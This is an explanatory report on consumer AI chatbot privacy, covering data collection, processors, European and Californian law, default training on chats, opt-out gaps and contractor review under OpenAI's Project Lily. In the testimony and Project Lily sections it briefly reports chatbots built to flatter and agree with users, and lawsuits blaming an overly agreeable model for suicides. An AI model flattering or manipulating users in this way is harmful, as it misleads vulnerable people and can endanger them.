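# Privacy Risks of Consumer AI Chatbots: What Is Collected, How Long It Is Kept and Who Else Handles It

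## What a chatbot service collects, and which companies handle it

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI service that a company offers to individuals, free or by subscription, under standard terms. The most widely used is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its main rivals are Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese service DeepSeek. People use these services for homework and computer code, and for matters they might once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a close friend. OpenAI said in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

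The law professor Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that no duty of confidentiality like a doctor's covers conversations with chatbots. What happens to them depends on the company's policies, the user's settings and the data protection law where the user lives. "Conversation data" means the prompts, replies, uploaded files and voice recordings, together with the account, device and usage records attached to them.

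ChatGPT is the best example to use here because it has most of the audience. According to figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, cited by Christakis, ChatGPT received 64.5% of visits to chatbot websites worldwide in January 2026, compared with 21.5% for Gemini and under 4% for each of the others.

### The route of one message

Suppose a woman in Lyon types into the free version of ChatGPT on her phone that she has had headaches for three weeks. When she presses send, the app transmits her message and some technical details to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026, version of 24 August), these details include her IP address (a number that identifies her internet connection and reveals her rough location), the date and time, and her device's name and operating system.

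OpenAI encrypts all ChatGPT conversations while they cross the network and while they are stored, according to its July announcement. This helps protect them from someone eavesdropping on a café's wifi or stealing a disk. OpenAI still has access to the conversations, because the model can only work on readable text.

The machines that run the model often belong to other companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud host from 2019 to 2023, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, but a chip shortage later pushed OpenAI to rent capacity wherever it could. By July 2025 its suppliers included Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, according to Reuters's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), dated 9 July, also includes Amazon and the chip maker Cerebras, with hosts in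 countries including Norway, Brazil and Japan. The list formally covers business customers' data, but a consumer's chat very likely runs on some of the same machines. In its consumer policy, OpenAI mentions only "hosting services" and "cloud services" and doesn't name the companies.

The model then produces a reply by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. Its input includes the latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and, if the user has switched on memory, possibly details from older conversations. Memory is a feature that stores facts or summaries from past chats for later use. If the system searches the web, it may send a query to an outside search company, and memory can affect what that query contains. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late 2026, gives the example of a restaurant search that ChatGPT refines with the user's location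 or diet. A search about headaches could similarly include a remembered diagnosis.

After the reply appears, the app gives the exchange a short title, such as "Headaches for three weeks", and saves it in her account history. The service keeps the exchange until she deletes it and for some time afterwards.

Automated systems also check prompts, replies and uploads for abuse, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a help page current in late 2026. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (4 May 2026) lists tools including classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threats or fraud), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal files. A message about headaches will rarely trigger any of these tools, but if it does, staff may read it. In its undated *Data usage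 for consumer services FAQ*, OpenAI asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", even though the service answers health questions on a large scale.

If memory is on, ChatGPT may also keep a note of the headaches. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so the note can remain after she deletes the conversation. Unless she has opted out, OpenAI may also use the conversation to train later models, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (13 March 2026). An undated OpenAI help page of the same title says the company first takes steps to reduce the personal information in training sets.

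Companies can change their terms on training quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI promised American users who link their medical records to ChatGPT that, whatever their settings, it would not train its models on the records or on any conversation that drew on them. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, limits that promise to the records. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the records to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

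### Why a conversation reveals more than a search

Search engines have collected health questions for two decades, but a chatbot conversation can reveal more about the person asking. Christakis illustrates this with two invented examples. One person types "symptoms headache nausea" into a search box. Another tells a chatbot that the headaches and nausea have lasted three weeks and are terrifying, that a wife already worried about her mother's diagnosis doesn't know, and that a specialist is unaffordable until next month. Besides the symptoms, the chatbot user has disclosed a marriage, a relative's illness and financial difficulty.

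Chatbots encourage users to disclose more than they would to a search engine, which only returns links, because they reply in a sympathetic tone and ask questions that lead users to explain further. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make the same point about dialogue in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a study of the privacy policies of six American developers. They add that people also share documents, images and recordings during these conversations.

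Christakis calls this a difference in kind, which is perhaps too strong. Ten years of search history can also expose a person's life, and the two products are merging, since ChatGPT now searches the web and Google puts AI answers on its search page. The new element seems to be that chatbot users explain how the details are connected, whereas someone reading a search log has to guess that the headache, the specialist's fees and the mother-in-law are related.

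### The kinds of data

OpenAI sets out what it collects from Europeans in the policy of 24 August 2026. The list has grown over time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Europe privacy policy, adding new data categories* describes how an update to the November 2024 version widened the description of user content to files, images, audio and video. For the woman in Lyon, the main kinds of data might look like this:

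| Kind of data | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | Her message about the headaches, and the reply |
| Files and images | A PDF of a blood test |
| Voice | A question she asks aloud, with her family talking in the background |
| Account details | Name, email address, date of birth, payment card if she subscribes |
| Device and location records | Phone identifier, the IP address that places her near Lyon, GPS position if she allows it |
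| Usage logs | When she opened the app, which features she used, which ads she viewed or hid |
| Memory | A note that she gets headaches |
| Safety flags | An automated mark on a message that mentions self-harm |
| Data from others | A purchase that an advertiser reports to OpenAI |

OpenAI's list of what it collects has no separate heading for memory or safety flags, though Christakis counts both as data that chatbot use generates. Unlike the other data, they may include things the user never typed, because the provider's systems can infer them. An inference may be wrong, or more revealing than anything in the original message. The user can inspect only part of this data. OpenAI describes the memory summary in a user's settings as a high-level view that may leave out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

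Voice recordings carry information that text lacks. They capture stress, hesitation and other signs of a speaker's emotional state, as Christakis notes, and they can pick up bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. If a user connects their phone's address book, OpenAI can upload it and check which contacts use its services, so the company also receives details of people who have never used ChatGPT.

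Some data comes from outside the app. Security partners send OpenAI information about fraud and abuse. Advertisers and "other data partners" send information such as purchases. OpenAI uses this information partly to choose more relevant ads for people on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription.

### Provider, processor and third party

The provider is the company that offers the chatbot and decides what to do with conversation data. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) calls such a company a "controller" and imposes most of its duties on controllers. For people in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), ChatGPT's controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin. For everyone else, including British users, it is OpenAI OpCo, in San Francisco.

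A processor handles personal data on the provider's instructions. Processors include cloud hosts and the outside firms that answer support requests or review flagged content. On its July 2026 list for business customers, OpenAI names two contractors that do both jobs: TaskUs, working from the Philippines, and Accenture, working from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The GDPR requires a contract that holds the processor to its instructions. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes legally becomes a controller, with a controller's liabilities.

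A third party is any other company that receives the data and may use it for its own purposes, such as the search and shopping partners that ChatGPT can pass information to. OpenAI tells users that these partners' own terms govern the data they receive and that users should read those terms first, though few people will do so in the middle of a conversation.

One company can hold different roles at once. Google is the provider of Gemini, and a processor when it rents servers to OpenAI.

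A provider can promise not to sell data and still share it with processors, because the work they do for the provider is not a sale. Christakis found some version of that promise at all five services in the study (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) in February 2026, and regards the promises as genuine. But users generally cannot find out which vendors see their conversations in readable form.

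### Consumer accounts and business contracts

Different rules apply if the woman types the same question about headaches into an account that her employer pays for. The employer is then normally the controller, and the chatbot company is the processor. Anthropic states in an undated help page on its Team and Enterprise plans that the customer decides how Anthropic may use the data, and that Anthropic does not train on that data unless the customer joins a special programme. For people who used Claude on their own account, Anthropic was itself the controller under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), a February 2025 version that the company has since replaced. OpenAI also does not train by default on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, according to its memory help page.

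Part of the reason is legal. A hospital or bank answers to its patients, clients and regulators for the data it sends out, so it needs a contract that limits what the chatbot company may do. Large customers also have bargaining power because they can take their business elsewhere, whereas an individual has to accept the standard terms or go without. Business customers also get more detailed information. OpenAI gives them a list of processors by name, country and task, while its consumer policy gives only general categories.

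However, a business account can be less private in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that the employer's administrators may be able to open the conversations. An employee who asks about a worrying symptom may reasonably mind the boss being able to read the message more than a chatbot company holding it.

### The basic legal rules

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Of the six available, chatbot companies rely mainly on consent, the performance of a contract with the user, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests require no prior consent, but the company must weigh its own interests against the user's, and the user has a right to object. In its August 2026 policy, OpenAI relies on contract to answer prompts, on legitimate interests to train its models and show generic ads, and on consent to personalise ads.

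Article 9 gives extra protection to health data, and to data on religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other matters. It forbids using such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The list doesn't include a contract with the user or the company's legitimate interests, so the grounds that cover an ordinary prompt may not be enough for one about a symptom. OpenAI's table of legal bases gives no separate ground for health data. IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*, an article on products that connect to medical records, identifies Article 9 as one of the main hurdles to offering them in Europe.

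The law also requires a company that collects personal data to tell people who it is, what it will do with the data and on what legal basis, how long it will keep the data (or how it decides), and who will receive it. The GDPR allows the company to identify recipients by name or by category, so a privacy policy can list "cloud services" without naming the providers. A similar duty applies to data that the company obtains from someone else, such as an advertiser.

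Personal data may leave the European Economic Area if the European Commission has found that the destination country protects data adequately, or if the sender uses standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. Otherwise, the transfer needs another safeguard or must fall under one of a few narrow exceptions. OpenAI, which processes Europeans' data in the United States and elsewhere, relies on both the Commission's adequacy findings and the standard clauses.

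The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the California Consumer Privacy Act is the broadest state law. King and colleagues list the six rights it gives residents: to know what a company has collected about them, to delete it, to correct it, to opt out of its sale or sharing, to limit the use of sensitive information, and to receive equal treatment after exercising any of these rights. Companies must also publish the categories of data they collected over the past twelve months, with the sources, the purposes and the third parties that received them. But the act does not forbid collection or require a company to have a legal basis before it starts collecting. None of the six rights expressly lets residents keep their conversations out of a training set, although the right to limit the use of sensitive information comes close.

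## The main views on whether users are adequately protected

Chatbot companies defend the protection their users have now. Most privacy scholars and campaigners find it too weak, but some want better defaults and clearer notices, while others want systems that the provider cannot look into at all. A more relaxed view is that search engines raised the same issues twenty years ago and existing law can handle them. These groups overlap. Meta runs a chatbot but has also built a mode in which it says it cannot read users' conversations, and Christakis belongs to almost all of the groups.

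### The providers' case

Providers argue that training models on real conversations benefits everyone. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", and Anthropic calls its own "Help Improve Claude", according to Christakis's February 2026 comparison. A model trained on thousands of badly phrased questions about headaches should answer the next one better.

Providers also want to see conversations to catch abuse. OpenAI therefore keeps even temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history and training, for up to 30 days, as Mireshghallah and Li note in *Position* (2025).

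Users who dislike these practices can change their settings. A ChatGPT user can delete a conversation and, as Christakis acknowledges, gives up fairly little by opting out of training, because chat history and all other features still work.

OpenAI makes the financial case for ads in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), published on 18 August, a week before it brought ads to 31 European countries. It says ads support free and low-cost access, and that only people on the Free and Go plans see them. OpenAI promises to label ads, keep them separate from answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. Users can control personalisation or pay for a plan without ads. Getting a capable model in exchange for seeing some ads, without advertisers reading the chats, could be a good bargain for someone who can't afford a subscription.

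Providers disagree about ads. The Star's *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* (2026) describes Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial, in which a man asks a chatbot for advice and gets an ad for a dating site in the middle of the answer. OpenAI says it does not put ads inside answers, so the commercial was not quite fair. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that Gemini had "no plans whatsoever" for ads.

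US Senator Ed Markey raised a different worry in January 2026, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and six other technology bosses, he warned that chatbot ads could exploit users' emotional connection with the product. Keeping chats away from advertisers doesn't remove that risk, because the provider chooses which ad to show and when.

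### What a promise not to sell data covers

The providers' simplest argument is "We never sell your data," and this promise gives users some protection. Providers usually word it to fit American state privacy laws. Christakis explains that, in practice, it means no outside company receives the conversations for its own independent commercial use. Under that promise, a data broker cannot buy a user's chat about headaches.

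A provider can make money from a conversation without selling it. It can use a chat to pick an ad and charge the advertiser for showing it, without handing over any data. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes the older online ad business as one in which companies collected people's data, inferred their interests and sold "access to us". Training a model on the chat isn't a sale either, and neither is moving data between services of the same company, which Christakis found to be part of the design at Gemini and Grok.

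De-identified data, from which a company has removed names and other identifiers, is another gap. The critical BMJ article *Advertising to the distressed* compares Grok's promise not to sell personal information with policy terms under which its provider shares aggregated and de-identified data with third parties, including advertisers. Both statements can be true, since data without identifiers may no longer count as personal information in law. But a long account of an illness, a marriage and a mother-in-law's diagnosis may still point to one family, even without names.

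### Defaults, fine print and a friendly interface

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, put the critics' case to a committee of the US House of Representatives in November 2025. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025), she described a "core misalignment" between how companies design chatbots and how the public uses them. In her account, people want to talk about their mental health without commercial pressure, but companies build chatbots that flatter and agree with users to keep them talking, and owe them no professional duty of care. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, protects records in a doctor's software but doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots.

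Critics mainly dispute the idea that users have agreed to these practices. American privacy law relies on "notice and consent", in which the company publishes its practices and the customer reads them and decides. King and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Their study found that all six developers trained on chats by default, so a user who does nothing is treated as having agreed. To find out what they have agreed to, users must read documents scattered across the companies' sites, which someone with an urgent health worry is unlikely to do. The researchers had to go through 28 documents for the six companies, according to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. OpenAI alone relied on at least six policies.

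Christakis reports that King and colleagues object to the wording of the setting "Improve the model for everyone" because it makes refusing feel selfish and doesn't explain what happens to the data.

King also worries about what companies can infer. In an example that Stanford HAI quotes, a user asks for heart-friendly recipes, the system classifies that person as medically vulnerable, the user sees ads for medicines, and the information eventually reaches an insurer. The last step is conjecture, but the earlier ones are plausible. OpenAI's American ad test, which began in February 2026, could draw on past chats when memory was on, though that doesn't mean it targeted ads by health.

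The critics were right to expect advertising in chatbots. In late 2024, when OpenAI said it had no current interest in putting ads in ChatGPT, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* advised readers to be sceptical, since Facebook, Instagram and search results had all started without ads. King told Congress in November 2025 to expect every developer to consider advertising. OpenAI began its test of ads in ChatGPT three months later.

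Researchers disagree about how harshly to judge the companies. Computer scientists Mireshghallah and Li describe "deceptive interfaces" and say that providers deliberately make opt-outs complex. They document the complexity well, but policies and screenshots can't show much about intent. Christakis is milder, reporting "structural opacity" rather than widespread abuse. But Christakis studied policies, help pages and settings screens, and did not audit the companies' internal practices, so this finding means only that the public record does not reveal widespread abuse.

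King would reverse the default and let companies train only on the chats of people who had opted in. Developers would also have to strip out personal information and, by default, drop whole conversations about health. They would presumably lose a lot of data, some of it useful. King accepts that there is a trade-off and asks whether better models are worth the loss of privacy, a decision that providers have mostly made for their users.

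### Systems that the provider cannot read

Clearer notices and better defaults would still leave users relying on the company's word. Privacy International points out that a company can change what it does with data through "a mere software update or a change of policy". For example, Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user sent feedback on them, but in September 2025 it began to train on them by default. OpenAI narrowed its promise about conversations that draw on medical records four months after making it.

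Switching off training does not stop a provider from reading chats. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can still do so if necessary, as heise online's *Confer* explains, because ordinary chats lack end-to-end encryption, which makes messages unreadable to the company carrying them. Some people therefore want technical barriers instead of promises. Christakis calls this "constraint-based" privacy and proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and other sensitive subjects.

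Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, thinks that an interface should accurately reflect how the technology behind it works. Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* recounts his argument that Signal is as private as it looks, while ordinary chatbots look like private conversations but aren't. His own chatbot, Confer, encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores. People with the technical knowledge can also check the code it runs, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot*.

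On 13 May 2026, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat, a mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta says that it processes these messages in a secure environment that it cannot see into, and that they disappear by default. It adds that rivals' incognito modes still let their providers see the questions and answers. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters at a briefing that "it doesn't always feel like you should have to share" such information with AI companies, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta launches WhatsApp incognito mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (2026).

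Meta's description of Incognito Chat is awkward for the rest of the industry because it comes from a company that depends on advertising revenue. If this description is accurate, a provider can run a popular chatbot without being able to read every conversation. But Incognito Chat is an extra mode, which Meta presents as one of several ways to use its AI, and it handled only text at launch.

A company can withdraw a technical protection, just as it can rewrite a policy. The announcement came days after Meta dropped encrypted direct messages on Instagram, as Gizmodo's *After Killing Encrypted DMs* pointed out. A company could also change its software without telling anyone, so Privacy International asks for outside audits as well as protections in code.

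The harder objection is that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation, as Christakis concedes in the second part of the study, from June 2026. Cathcart answers that the chatbot will steer users towards help, refuse harmful requests and eventually stop replying. That may be enough when someone asks for dangerous instructions, but it does less when a user describes a plan to hurt somebody, because no human will find out.

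### The comparison with search engines

Christakis calls it a "natural objection" that the privacy risks of chatbots are not new, but doesn't name anyone who makes it. Search engines also store people's questions and use them to improve the product and sell ads, and European courts and regulators have already dealt with much of this. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search company is a data controller and that people can ask it to remove certain results about them. In *Planet49* (2019), the court required active consent before a site places advertising cookies. On this view, the existing rules also apply to chatbots.

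Two organizations make a similar argument about police access in the United States. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that prompts and replies are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits when providers may disclose their users' communications. Search queries already qualify as contents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, relies on the Fourth Amendment, which protects letters, emails and search prompts from unreasonable searches. EFF argues that the police therefore need a warrant to obtain chats, and says this protection "already exists".

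These are strong arguments about what the state may take. They don't show that users have enough protection from the provider, and EFF doesn't claim that they do.

US regulators have a mixed record of policing what companies themselves do with data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted against the therapy service BetterHelp, the prescription service GoodRx and the fertility app Flo for disclosing users' health data. It made BetterHelp pay $7.8 million. Existing law can therefore reach such conduct, but King, who cites these cases, adds that the practices persist. The agency has also forced three companies to delete AI systems built with personal information. King and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the three was a large chatbot developer.

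Europe has stricter rules, but the EU lawmaker Sandro Gozi has asked whether they can prevent ad targeting with sensitive information from chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). He asked days after OpenAI brought ads to the continent, and his question doesn't prove that there is a gap in the rules.

Christakis considers the search comparison "partly right and partly wrong". The GDPR applies to both products, and the rules on erasure, advertising consent and transparency carry over. The existing legal machinery needs refinement, not replacement. But Christakis lists five differences. Two are the depth of what people disclose and the sympathetic interface that draws it out. The others concern what happens afterwards:

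- Anonymising queries after a set period, a remedy from the search era, does less good when the provider stores whole conversations.
- Employees who review chats see far more of a person's life than those who review search queries.
- A chatbot company trains its model on conversations, and the model could memorise a passage and repeat it to a stranger. Search engines generally don't use individual queries this way.

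Chatbots and search engines seem to differ only in degree in how they store and review what users type, and stricter versions of the old rules could address those differences. Training is the most likely to raise a new problem, but the evidence is incomplete. When King testified in November 2025, researchers had shown that models memorise text from the web, but had not yet shown this for consumer chats. Comparing chatbots with search helps identify which laws apply, but not whether those laws are strict enough for what people now type.

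### Where the views part

Nobody in this argument denies that providers store conversations, or that most of them can read what they store. The disagreements are narrower, and evidence can settle some of them:

- Do the settings really stop training and reading by staff, or do exceptions undo them?
- When a user deletes a conversation, what remains, and for how long?
- How often do stored chats reach courts, police, hackers or the public?
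- Can a provider fund a free service with ads without building profiles from what people confide?
- What do trackers, the code that advertising and analytics companies place in sites and apps, report about chatbot users? A promise not to sell data may not answer this.
- Does it matter whose servers hold the conversations, and in which country?
- Do users understand the bargain well enough for their consent to mean anything?
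- If protection falls short, should the remedy come from enforcing present law, writing new law, or building systems that keep the provider out?

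## Whether users control training on their conversations and reading by staff

Most chatbot users can stop the company from training on their future conversations. OpenAI says the ChatGPT setting that does this also keeps those conversations from the contractors who rate its replies. But staff can still read chats for other reasons, and clicking a thumbs-up icon can override the user's choice for the whole conversation.

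### From saved chat to training data

Suppose the woman in Lyon has never opened ChatGPT's settings. Training is on by default, so OpenAI may select her conversation about the headaches for training, including the replies and any files she attached, such as the PDF of her blood test. OpenAI's help pages on training don't give the share of conversations it selects or its method of choosing them.

OpenAI says on its consumer privacy page that it then works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", so some may remain.

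A person may read the conversation and rate whether the reply was accurate, clear or too flattering. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer, then train the chatbot to give replies that this model scores highly. Developers may also train on conversations that nobody has read.

During training, the model learns to predict the next word in a sentence. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page from July 2026, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make a better prediction more likely. It repeats this across millions of sentences.

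This is why nobody can simply remove a conversation from a trained model. The woman's chat shifted many of the model's parameters by tiny amounts, as did a vast number of other texts, so there is no separate file of it for an engineer to delete. OpenAI can drop the chat from its training set, but that only affects later models. The reliable way to remove its influence from an existing model is to train that model again without it, which is extremely expensive. King and colleagues recount that the three companies the FTC forced to delete AI systems had to destroy the algorithms as well as the data.

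Christakis cites recent findings that commercial models can reproduce thousands of words they were trained on. OpenAI says its models do not keep copies of their training data, and compares them to a teacher who can explain a subject without reciting the textbook. But on the same page it acknowledges a risk of "repeating training data", which it tries to reduce by removing duplicates. A private chat that appears once in the training set is much less likely to be reproduced than a famous text that appears hundreds of times, but the risk is probably not zero.

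### What companies allow themselves to do

King and colleagues examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, these six companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to related documents. They also opened new accounts and collected the policies that appeared during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They sorted the contents by hand under headings drawn mainly from California's privacy law and partly from the GDPR, and added new headings for training practices that neither law addresses.

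All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, and some offered no opt-out. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive details about a person's health or body. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats and on customer data from their other products.

Anthropic switched to training by default only in September 2025, four months after the date of the policies used in this count. The published study presumably accounts for the later change, and the finding was right by that autumn in any case.

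A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and training on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. The plaintiffs filed it on 13 October 2026, the day before eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court has ruled on these allegations. As of August 2026, OpenAI's training page says that a parent may be able to control the training setting on a linked teen account, but this does not cover teenagers who sign up alone.

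The five services Christakis compared include Grok and DeepSeek but not Meta AI or Microsoft's Copilot, which are built into larger products whose data practices would also have to be compared. The study covers only adults and typed conversations. Christakis collected all the policies, help pages and screenshots between 1 and 23 February 2026, and reported vague or contradictory passages as findings instead of guessing what they meant.

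Studies like these can show what rights a company has reserved and what it has told its users. This matters legally because the FTC can act against an American company that breaks its published policy. But the studies can't show whether a company uses a right it has reserved, how many conversations are involved, or whether the training switch works. For example, a policy may say that "authorized personnel" can read chats without saying how many people that includes.

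### The settings, service by service

The ChatGPT row in this table comes from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* as of 4 November 2026. The other rows come from Christakis's comparison, so they describe the services as of 23 February 2026.

| Service | Training by default | How to opt out | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Settings, Data controls, turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Nothing; chat history stays |
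| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Saved history, and outside the EEA and UK also features that rely on saved chats |
| Claude | On | Settings, Privacy, turn off "Help Improve Claude" | No stated loss of features |
| Grok | On | Separate privacy settings on X and on grok.com | No loss of access |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits training; default unclear | Policy mentions an opt-out, but the route is unclear | Unclear |

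Opting out of training in ChatGPT is simple and users lose little by doing it, but the opt-out has gaps. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only in that browser. Voice mode has a separate control, and so does Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for the extra material in a user's coding environment. Archiving a chat does not affect whether OpenAI can train on it. OpenAI promises only that "new conversations" will stay out of training after a user opts out, so the promise does not cover earlier chats.

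Existing Claude users saw the training setting on a screen where they had to accept new terms by 28 September 2025, and new users see it when they sign up. This is better than hiding it in a menu, but Anthropic turned the setting on by default and keeps chats much longer if users leave it on. Grok users need to check two places for their training settings. In January 2026, X also revised its terms so that "Content" includes prompts and replies, and it claims broad rights to reuse them.

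Users who refuse training give up the most with Google, because its "Keep Activity" setting controls both whether Gemini saves their chats and whether Google can use them to improve its models. A user who wants to return to one conversation as her symptoms change over several weeks has to leave the setting on and accept that use. If she turns it off, her new chats won't appear in her saved activity, but Google will still keep them for up to 72 hours.

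Christakis argues that people often use a chatbot as a working space, so losing their history is a real penalty for refusing training. OpenAI lets users refuse training and keep their history, so Google's design doesn't seem technically necessary, though Google may have other reasons for it.

Four of the five services also offer a temporary or private mode that keeps a single conversation out of training. On ChatGPT, if the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting.

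### How an opt-out can fail

The exception people are most likely to overlook is the feedback button. Suppose the woman has turned training off, then taps the thumbs-up icon on a helpful ChatGPT answer about migraines. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation, including whatever she wrote earlier about her marriage or money. Christakis found this rule at both ChatGPT and Grok in February, and OpenAI's help page still contained it in November. Google's promise not to use chats when "Keep Activity" is off also depends on the user not sending feedback.

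OpenAI discloses the rule on its help pages, and there is a reason for it, since a rating of one reply is hard to interpret without the messages that led to it. But someone who taps an icon beside one reply probably thinks they are rating only that reply. Christakis recommends that a feedback click never silently override an opt-out. Asking users for permission when they click would be enough, and people who wanted to help could still say yes.

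A narrower exception applies to Daybreak, one of OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work. During Daybreak sessions, OpenAI may train on a user's content even when the account's training switch is off. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen its safeguards against the use of its models for cyberattacks. Few people who use ChatGPT for everyday questions will encounter this exception.

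Opt-outs are also hard to interpret, because companies use "improve" for several activities. Christakis lists training new models, refining their behaviour with techniques such as reinforcement learning, building the classifiers that detect abuse, and general product analysis. A user who turns off "Improve the model for everyone" can't tell from the label which of these will stop.

Reading by people is a separate matter from training, and the switch stops only part of it. In a help page dated to 2 December 2026, OpenAI gives four reasons why its staff and "trusted service providers" may look at a user's content:

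- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to answer a support request or fix a fault in the product
- to handle legal matters
- to improve the model, unless the user has opted out

So an opt-out removes only the last of these reasons for staff to read conversations. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it, trains them in privacy and logs every access. These controls are sensible, but users can't see the log. Christakis suggests that providers should, where feasible, tell users when someone has escalated their conversation for review, or at least show them what kinds of access have taken place.

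### Project Lily

Before September 2026, OpenAI's help pages said that people might review chats, but the public had little idea of the scale. On 14 September, Cox (2026), a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, published *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, which drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. Cox found that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations with ChatGPT and to rate and criticise its replies. The contractors could see whole conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information.

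The contractors did not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they saw a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. This sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they might live. The memory feature is meant to make replies more personal, and few users would expect reviewers to see this information too.

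The work had a fairly benign purpose. According to the internal documents, contractors were teaching ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human. King had criticised such flattery before Congress, and several lawsuits blame an earlier, overly agreeable model for users' suicides. Correcting this behaviour would be difficult without looking at some real conversations. OpenAI could have looked only at conversations from people who had knowingly volunteered, but it would have had fewer to choose from, and volunteers might not be typical.

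Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that people read their chats, and the worker said "No". One worker can't know what hundreds of millions of users believe, but the answer is plausible because using the product looks like a private exchange with a machine.

OpenAI did not deny the review. It told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the contractors, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after the article was published. The December help page discloses that outside companies may read chats. It lists them alongside "a limited number" of authorised staff, and few readers would infer from this wording that hundreds of contractors are involved.

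If OpenAI follows its stated rules, Project Lily should contain chats only from people who left training on or sent feedback, but outsiders can't check this. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that same month. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations.

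### What Privacy Filter removes

OpenAI says it cleans the prompts with a tool called Privacy Filter. OpenAI (2025) had described the tool by August 2025, and a version for anyone to download followed on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Privacy Filter is a small language model that labels text instead of writing it. It reads a passage in one go, marks the stretches that look like private information, and replaces each with a tag.

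In its announcement, OpenAI lists eight kinds of information that the model is meant to detect: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's sample email, the model masks the names of the sender and the recipient, a launch date, a file number, an email address and a phone number, and leaves the rest readable.

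The filter performed well in testing. On a corrected version of a standard benchmark, it found about 98% of the personal details, and about 97% of what it masked was personal. But at that detection rate, a batch of chats containing 10,000 personal details would reach reviewers with nearly 200 of them unmasked.

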